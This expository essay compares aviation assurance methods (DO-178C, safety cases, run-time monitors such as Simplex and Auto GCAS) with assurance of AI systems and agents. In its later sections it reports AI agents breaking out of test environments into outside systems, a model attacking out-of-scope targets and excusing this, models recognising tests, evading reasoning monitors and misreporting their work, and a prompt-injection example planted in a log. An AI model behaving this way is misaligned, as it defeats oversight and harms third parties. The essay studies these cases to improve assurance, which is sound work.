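If the objectives in DO-178C all serve a few general claims, an authority could ask for those claims directly and let the developer choose how to support them. An international working group set out to write these claims. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) presents the result, three properties that a product should possess. The spoiler function can illustrate each one.

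**Intent** means that the engineers' definition of the system's behaviour correctly and completely describes the behaviour people want. Pilots and passengers want the spoilers to reduce lift after touchdown and never in flight. The engineers defined this as "armed, and weight on at least one leg". To argue for intent, the developer has to consider cases such as a crosswind landing in which one wheel touches the runway, the spoilers begin to open, and the aircraft bounces.

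Correctness means that the implementation does what the engineers defined, in all foreseeable operating conditions. A program is incorrect if misplaced brackets make it open the spoilers whenever the right leg carries weight. It is also incorrect if it works on a smooth runway but misreads a flickering sensor on a rough one.

The third property, innocuity, covers any part of the program that the defined behaviour does not require. Suppose the program still contains a routine that mechanics once used to open the panels for inspection. The developer may leave it in, but must show that it cannot cause unacceptable harm, for example because it cannot run while the engines are on.

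Under Intent, the developer's argument must also cover whether the requirement was the right one, which DO-178C leaves to other people. Innocuity is awkward for machine learning because nobody can identify which weights in a neural network the detector does not need, the way a programmer can point to the mechanics' routine. The developer would instead have to argue about what the network's outputs can affect.

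Supporters hoped that the FAA would issue an advisory circular recognizing the Overarching Properties, as it did for DO-178C. The three one-sentence properties are easy to agree with, but they make it harder for a developer to know when the work is finished than DO-178C's 71 objectives do. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) therefore explains how to build an argument that a system has the properties, and how to judge one. Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis and employed Wasson, paid for part of her work.

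### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby thought that safety cases had served traditional systems well but were "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) keeps the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but makes the reasoning stricter.

Bloomfield and Rushby want nearly every step in a safety argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are true. Engineers often accept a weaker step, in which the evidence only makes the conclusion seem likely. For the detector, the step from the miss rate to the failure rate becomes deductive only if the team adds the claim that misses in successive images are independent. The team would then have to look for evidence for that claim, and would probably discover that it is false. Some doubt always remains, but this method confines most of it to the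 bottom of the argument, where people judge whether each piece of evidence supports the claim directly above it.

The two also separate general theories from the particular case. If specialists have already explained what static analysis can prove and under what conditions, a team only has to show that its project meets those conditions.

The case is ready when no one can find a defeater that would change the decision. Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters systematic, and teams may write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the developers of Assurance 2.0 reject expressing confidence as one number.

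*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to advanced AI. A team can gather evidence that refutes a defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has done one or the other for every defeater, the case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported. This rule is demanding for AI models because people keep finding new ways to attack them after release. The paper therefore proposes a way to prioritize defeaters.

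### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. He concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a hot air pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger.

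The Nimrod did have a safety case, which BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the ministry accepted the work as finished. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

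Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees this as a weakness of the method, not just of the people who used it. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice favourable evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also points out that advocates have offered little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the same concern about AI, where developers can have a very large commercial interest in a favourable answer.

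Defenders reply that searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases directly oppose this bias. They can also cite Haddon-Cave himself, who wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and clearer, and have them written by people who know the aircraft. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners, collects common weaknesses and good practice for the same purpose. And a company working through the objectives in DO-178C wants to pass just as much.

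The replies show that a safety case can be better than the Nimrod's, but searching for defeaters helps only if the searchers want to find some. Colleagues with the same deadline could write a counter-case as half-hearted as the original. Appointing an independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod project had one. Putting numbers on confidence doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Defeater Cards* warns, people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour.

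Rushby's remark about DO-178B also supports caution about replacing it. If nobody knows why the old method worked, we can't tell what aviation would lose without it. This is a good reason to use an explicit argument alongside the objectives at first, as *Explicate '78* makes possible, before letting it replace any of them.

### Early safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers began to borrow the idea in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In August of that year the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI reasoned that a developer could rely on tests showing that existing models lacked the abilities needed to cause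 certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but would need a different argument for more capable models.

Many developers had also published safety frameworks, which describe the main risks and what the company plans to do about them. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues saw safety cases as a way to put those plans into practice.

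In November 2024 AISI published a template for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, deals with models that hide their abilities and aims while pursuing goals their developers do not want. AISI later worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on a sketch of a safety case about stolen data.

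| Sketch | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. | Its results on test tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack |
| Scheming | The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. | Tests of whether it can scheme, do harm or get around safeguards |
| Stolen data | A model used inside the company will not smuggle out sensitive data. | An exercise in which one team tries to make the model succeed and another tries to stop it |

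These demonstrated how to argue for safety, so no authority had to accept or reject them. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* calls itself a small step and says it lacks details a strong case would need. An argument that a model is unable to cause harm also stops holding as models improve. A developer could hardly have made that argument in July 2026 for the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

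Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, he gives the example of a dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Someone who has to write down why clean test results imply safe deployment will quickly run into that problem. Safety engineers are less satisfied with frontier AI safety cases, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to rethink their foundations. They define a safety case as concerning a system in a given context, whereas much of the early AI work concentrates on what the model can do.

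### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further than a sketch because the company intends to use it. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

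In effect, the claim is that a given training run is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's guidelines call for three kinds of support:

- Evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. Staff and AI agents review the training data so that the run does not reward cheating, and testers track whether the model can tell when they are testing it.
- Evidence about containment. Teams use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains, and then repair the gaps they find.
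- Evidence about monitoring. A live system looks for misaligned actions, and the company keeps records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

One safeguard uses monitors to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A defeater for this safeguard is that the model might learn to leave out its bad intentions. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that give rewards during training, so that the model has less reason to make it look good.

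The reviewers are senior managers. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), they include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

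In his blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that they rely on listing risks. Rushby and his colleagues make a similar objection to DO-178C, since someone must still argue that a list of sensible practices is enough when taken together.

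By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and receive some of the documentation for its safety cases. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

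Apollo's assignment looks most like the review of an argument. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

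Apollo will have training data, test results and monitoring records. Records that show no sign of an attempt are weak evidence that none occurred, unless the monitors could have detected one. A good reviewer would therefore test the monitors before relying on the records.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much more restrictive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings and say how any redactions limit its conclusions. An aviation authority, however, can ask for any record behind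 a developer's summary and refuse approval if the answer is unsatisfactory. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such checks are a routine part of quality assurance in aviation.

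## The view that assurance should rest on simple checks around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) applies their ideas about safety arguments to systems that contain machine learning. They argue that engineers need to know almost completely how a critical component behaves before they can trust it, and that nobody can know this about a large neural network. They would therefore leave the AI untrusted and surround it with simpler parts, preferably conventional software, that limit what it can do.

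They call this the "dependability perspective" and contrast it with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) are blunter in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They consider aligning opaque models an intractable problem, and want engineers to give up on "Safe AI" and build systems that use AI safely.

The case for this view is partly economic. A program that keeps a drone inside a boundary can be short enough for engineers to verify with the methods of DO-178C. It doesn't get harder to verify as the AI grows more complex, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that engineers need not verify it again when they change the AI. Retraining, a serious problem when someone has to approve the model itself, is therefore a much smaller one when assurance rests on the check.

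### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor can override the AI. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the approach to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. The computer scientist Lui Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 and summarized it as using "simplicity to control complexity". A Simplex system has a high-performing controller that nobody can verify and a lower-performing one that engineers understand thoroughly. The second takes over before the first can do harm.

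The industry standard is F3269, from the standards organization ASTM. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current one, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), still has them mainly in mind but allows for some uses on crewed aircraft and on the ground. With an AI pilot as the untrusted "complex function", the system works like this:

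1. The AI proposes a command, such as a speed and direction.
2. An input manager checks the data that the trusted parts will use. It might reject a position reading that the aircraft could not have reached since the previous one.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, or the AI's command, with a threshold.
4. If the threshold has been passed, the monitor tells a switch to ignore the AI and take commands from a "recovery function", the safe fallback.
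5. The monitor may give control back once the AI's behaviour is acceptable again. Designers have to prevent the switch from flipping rapidly back and forth.

ASTM distinguishes the threshold from the bounds the aircraft must never cross. Crossing a bound means the whole arrangement has failed, so the threshold has to lie far enough inside the bound for the fallback to work.

Run-time assurance doesn't lower the standard of evidence. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, Nagarajan and colleagues require the trusted parts that guard it to meet the highest assurance level, level A. The developer still does the level A work, but on a much smaller program. The AI can then be a commercial product whose source code only the vendor has seen.

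The arrangement resembles checking the output of an unqualified code generator, except that a code generator's output is checked during development, when an engineer can correct whatever the checker rejects. If a check rejects the AI's output in flight, something else has to take control immediately.

### A geofence for a delivery drone

Suppose an AI flies a delivery drone that must stay within a geofence, a virtual boundary around an industrial site. The fallback brakes the drone to a hover. The monitor has to trigger the fallback while there is still room to stop, so its margin must cover the distance flown before the brakes take hold, any speed the AI adds in that time, the braking distance, and the error in the measured position.

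margin = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* + *e*

Here *v* is the speed toward the fence, *t* is the delay, *a* is the greatest acceleration the AI could command, *b* is the deceleration under braking, and *e* is the position error. In this invented example, the delay is 0.5 seconds: 0.2 until the next position reading, 0.1 to calculate and switch, and 0.2 for the motors to respond. The drone can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 4, and its position reading may be wrong by 3 metres.

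| Speed toward the fence | Distance flown during the delay | Braking distance | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.9 m | 5.3 m | 3 m | 11 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.4 m | 16.5 m | 3 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 3 m | 71 m |

An engineer who assumed that the drone would hold a steady 20 metres per second during the delay would calculate a margin of 63 metres. If the AI accelerated instead, the drone could cross the fence by up to 8 metres. The monitor has to allow for the worst command the AI could give, because nobody has shown that the AI won't give it.

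On a site 200 metres wide, a fixed margin of 71 metres on each side would leave the AI a strip 58 metres across. ASTM allows the threshold to vary, so the monitor can recalculate the margin from the current speed and let a slow drone come within 11 metres of the fence. Researchers are still working on how to balance safety against needless interruptions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), switching rules that engineers calculate in advance need little computing power in flight but can be overcautious.

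### When a guard can fail

The monitor must detect the hazard in time, and the fallback must be safe from every state in which the monitor may invoke it. In a strong tailwind the drone might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, and from full speed it would need about 19 metres more than the table allows. A hover is safe only until the battery runs out, so the fallback also needs a way to land. Nagarajan and colleagues require a working monitor and a working fallback for every condition in which the complex function will operate. If either is missing, the developer has to build it or prohibit flight in those conditions, for example by lowering the speed limit on windy days.

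Proving in advance that a fallback is always safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it can verify a safe sequence of commands to follow it, and otherwise carries out the last sequence that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on the checking program and its model of how the aircraft move.

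The guard and the AI must also not fail from the same cause. If both get their position from one satellite receiver and its reading is wrong by 100 metres, the guard may place the drone well inside the fence after it has left. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists other things the two may share that a safety case must examine, including power, processors, memory and communication links. The guard can also fail on its own, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

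For these reasons Hobbs and colleagues do not accept run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose a guard fails once in 10,000 uses. If it has to step in once every 100 flight hours, the drone will leave the site about once in a million hours. If a worse AI makes the same guard step in every hour, the drone will leave about once in 10,000 hours.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

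ASTM's first example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human error. Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a tight turn, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to prevent them, and the Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014.

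Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning to project the aircraft's path over a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot is the complex function, and this manoeuvre is the fallback. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighters often fly low on purpose, and repeated interruptions would be dangerous in combat, so the system has to wait until the last moment when it can still physically prevent a crash.

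Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

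AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 rescues and 13 pilots. AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 collisions with the ground. Both organizations helped build the system, and neither count includes needless activations or crashes it failed to prevent. Even so, the rescues are good evidence that a simple guard can work when placed around a controller nobody can verify. However, this hazard is unusually easy to define, because terrain is fixed and mapped. Avoiding other aircraft is a different problem, and the developers built a separate system for it.

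### ACAS Xu with a safety net

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, chooses its advice from a table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and so on, the table scores advisories such as a hard left turn, and the system issues the one with the highest score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers thinned it out about 180-fold. Recent models of one flight computer have only 512 megabytes of memory.

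Neural networks can compress the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the best-known version, in which 45 small networks each handle one part of the problem. But a compressed table contains errors, and a single wrong advisory could turn an aircraft toward the one it should avoid.

A safety net stores the correct advice for the cases the network gets wrong. Christensen and colleagues describe how an earlier team built one for ACAS Xu, with the aircraft speeds and one other input held constant. The team divided the range of the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, it used verification software to try to prove that the network could give only advice consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the team put the table's entries for that box into the safety net. A conventional program first looks for the current situation in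 the safety net, and consults the network only if the situation isn't there. The two best networks agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Their safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks themselves.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the neural networks with the tables at every entry. The best network designs matched at least 97% of the entries, and the safety net corrected the rest. Together, the network and safety net were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

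The table specifies the right answer for every listed input, so engineers know which of the network's answers are wrong. That makes a network that is right 95% of the time acceptable here, though it would be unacceptable on its own. No such table exists for camera images, so the developers of the camera-based traffic detector could not say which aircraft it would miss.

The guarantee has limits even for ACAS Xu. Real aircraft are usually between the points in the table, and checking each point does not cover those gaps, as proofs for whole boxes do. The full ACAS X systems also have up to 10,000 times as many cases as the simplified ones. Finally, even a perfect safety net only makes the system follow the table, including any bad turns the table recommends.

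### Guards that need AI themselves

The geofence monitor needs only a position and a speed, but a guard for the traffic detector would have to determine whether there is a glider ahead, which is the neural network's job. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge this limit in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. A system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely, but in autonomous vehicles machine learning builds that model, and they do not think anyone can assure its accuracy.

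Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diversity, which means guarding one kind of AI with a different kind or a different sensor. For example, the detector's guard might use radar. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that a second copy of the same network would share its faults. Different designs can still fail on the same inputs, so diversity gives weaker assurance than a conventional guard would.

### Guards around AI agents

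A company might use an AI agent to buy supplies, with limits of $500 per order and $50,000 per month. A small conventional program, the gate, controls access to the company's account. The agent sends each order to the gate, which checks the supplier, the amount and the month's total, then pays or refuses. Engineers can verify the gate without knowing anything about the agent's language model. Similarly, an operating system can refuse to let the agent change a protected file, whatever the agent's reason for trying. These checks have to cover every route to the account or the file, much as F3269 requires a monitor for every operating condition.

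Software has an advantage over a drone here, because refusing an order usually leaves things as they were and needs no braking distance. But if the gate reads a total that the bank updates every ten minutes, and the agent places two $500 orders a minute, the company could overspend by $10,000 before the next update. The gate can avoid this by adding each order to its own running total before paying.

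Refusal is not always a safe fallback either. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted the old copies but not yet written the new ones. If the gate blocks it at that point, the company loses the records. The designers should arrange the task so that it either finishes completely or leaves everything unchanged.

These guards work because someone can state the harm as a condition that a program can check. But many harms depend on meaning. A gate can check an email's recipients and whether it has an attachment, but not whether the email misleads a customer about a refund. It can stop an agent from publishing a program without approval, but it can't check whether the program does what the customer wanted. For agents built on general-purpose language models, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify and check. They also point out that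 an agent that works perfectly can still cause harm, for example if someone asks it to help find weaknesses in other people's computers.

Harm can also build up through many small steps. If a gate lets a pricing agent change a price by up to 2% a day, and the agent lowers it by 1% every day, the price will have halved after 69 days without the gate refusing any change. A limit on the total change would prevent this, provided that somebody thought of it. Setting a limit is harder when the steps are of different kinds. An agent might look up an employee's address, working hours and holiday dates, each for a separate legitimate reason, then put them together in a public document. A drone's position, speed and battery charge are enough to work out whether it can still stop in time, but no short list of numbers can adequately summarize everything an agent has read and done.

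Conventional checks can still do more than enforce limits, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI might plan a week of deliveries, and a short program could confirm that every driver gets enough rest and no van is scheduled to be in two places at once. For tasks without such a check, Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the guard will often have to be another AI. They want such guards to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating this requires evidence about how an AI behaves, which simple guards were supposed to make unnecessary.

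A company can reduce that work by giving the agent a narrower job. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might do and work out how dependable it needs to be. Engineers can do this for an agent that only buys supplies, for example, because they know which accounts it can use and what it may order.

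## The view that general-purpose agents fall outside these standards

OpenAI sells an agent meant for much broader work than buying supplies. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), the company introduced "dots" in late September as an agent "built to handle everything". Each has its own cloud computer, can work day and night, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

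Sceptics think aviation's methods cannot show that a general-purpose agent is safe. Between them, they argue that these methods assume software has an intended function, a bounded set of operating conditions, requirements that explain everything it does, and a fixed version, and that its faults appear in tests just as they would in service. They say none of these assumptions holds for such an agent.

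Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf made much of this case in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), before most agents existed. She argued that developers of general models do not define the conditions in which the models should work, and that the models have so many possible applications that assessing the risk is "intractable". Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA certifies a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and has no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies the argument to military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general benchmarks as evidence because a good score on puzzles does not show that a model can help find military targets.

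*Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies autonomous systems, as saying that generative AI "is simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". The paper itself makes a narrower claim, that the danger is greatest where a system's choices are partly random and its mistakes could be disastrous. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that showing an AI system can make a decision in an air taxi does not settle whether anyone has authorized it to do so.

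### What aviation takes for granted

Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that performs a wide range of tasks instead of "a single, narrowly defined function". An agent built to handle everything might delete family photographs, pay the wrong bill or cancel someone's surgery. Engineers can't grade the failures without a list of the agent's functions, so they don't know how much evidence to collect. European legislators faced the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the AI Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, and that legislators added rules for general models after ChatGPT appeared.

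Stating the function is not enough, because a system can do what its users want and still hurt someone. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. A system requirement is that the car move into the right lane for its next turn. A safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver travelling at a legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. She criticizes AI developers for equating safety with alignment, which concerns whether a system does what people intend.

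Engineers also need to know the conditions in which the system will work, called its operational design domain. Researchers have made this concept quite precise for aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) sets out dimensions for defining a domain, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives a mathematical method for deriving one from data. Such methods suit conditions that engineers can measure. If a drone flies well in winds of 8 and 12 metres per second, it will probably fly well at 10. An agent's situations consist largely of text, where a tiny difference can change the outcome. One stray space in a command can make a computer delete a whole disk instead of one folder. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) points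 out that even for ordinary autonomous systems, the description of the domain depends on people's understanding of how conditions vary.

Reviewers can explain what the spoiler software does by tracing its behaviour to a requirement, because the design determines the behaviour. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. If an agent behaves oddly, engineers cannot tell from its design whether the behaviour was isolated or part of a pattern.

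Approval also applies to only one version of the software, because evidence about that version may not describe the next one. Testers also assume that a fault occurs under the same conditions whether or not the software is being tested. A program that divides by wheel speed fails whenever the speed is zero, in the laboratory or on the runway. Some AI models, however, can recognize tests and behave differently in them. Ordinary software can do this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Investigators could find the code responsible, but nobody can read a model's weights that way.

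### Operational requirements for a server agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to look after the 200 servers that run its online shop. The agent installs security updates, frees disk space, restarts failed programs and investigates alerts at night. DO-330 would not apply unless the company's industry adopted it. But the agent does work that engineers would otherwise do or check, so DO-330's questions are reasonable to ask.

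The company first has to write the tool operational requirements. DO-330 calls for requirements that someone can verify, which rules out "Keep the servers running and secure" because no tester could determine when the agent had met it. "When a disk is more than 90% full, delete temporary files older than seven days" is verifiable, but an engineer could write a ten-line program to do that. The company wants an agent to handle problems nobody predicted, such as a disk filling up overnight for an unexpected reason, and nobody has written requirements for those problems.

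The company can partly avoid this problem by specifying results. For example, it might require the shop to be working again within ten minutes of an alert, whatever the cause. Testers can check this by breaking test servers in many different ways and timing the repairs. But suppose the shop fails because a faulty firewall rule is blocking customers, and the agent turns off the whole firewall. The shop is working again in two minutes, but anyone on the internet can now try to reach the customer database. So the requirements must also cover what the agent may not do, and that list has no obvious end. Under DO-330, the company itself would have to judge whether the list was sufficient.

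### The agent's operational environment

The server agent's operational environment is much larger than a workstation. It includes the servers, the commands the agent can run, the passwords it holds and all the text it reads. Some of that text comes from strangers, whereas a code generator reads only the models that the project's own engineers drew. For example, a web server's log records the addresses that visitors request, so a visitor could request an address that contains the words "delete the backups". When the agent reads the log, it might treat those words as an instruction.

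The agent also changes its environment as part of its job. Under DO-330, the test machines should resemble the servers, but if the agent installs 30 updates a month, the two will soon differ.

In 2026 several developers discovered that their agents could reach more than they had thought. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later. It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its testing environments more thoroughly. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar, less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's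 system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website, explains that an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, giving the model internet access.

### Functions nobody asked for

DO-330 requires a description of every function a tool has. The server agent's vendor could not write one, because the underlying model can also translate poetry, draft contracts and write programs that attack other computers. The developer of an ordinary tool can often disable an unwanted function. The agent's functions are not separate, because the skill that lets it write a script to update 200 servers also lets it write one to erase them.

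Tests in 2026 suggest that a company's instructions about what is out of bounds only weakly constrain an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. AISI also ran simulations with GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots at their launch. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes runs in which the model attacked simulated targets even though testers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. The model sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then excused the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

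These results don't show how often a server agent would misbehave. AISI gave the model cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have recognized that it was in a simulation. Many of the real incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. But the model left the scope even though the testers had stated it clearly, which is the important point for a safety assessment.

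Scope was also one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that the model had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization. She told the Wall Street Journal that developers have to balance staying within scope against persisting when a task "hits friction".

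Ordinary tools don't pose this trade-off. When a qualified tool encounters a locked file, it can stop and report an error, which is usually the right response. An agent that stopped at every obstacle would be of little use, so developers train agents to look for another way to finish the task. Whether working around a locked file is acceptable depends on why somebody locked it.

### Updates and change control

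A DO-330 qualification is easy to reuse only while the tool's version stays the same, and the server company might not know when its agent's version changes. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that almost all the non-Chinese agents in a survey depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The firm that sells an agent therefore often does not control the model inside it.

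Dots changed considerably in little more than two months. By 2 December, OpenAI had expanded the family of models behind them and made them less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given. Most customers will welcome this. But if the server company requires its agent to ask before restarting the payment server, its engineers need to know whether the agent will treat permission given on Monday as still valid on Thursday.

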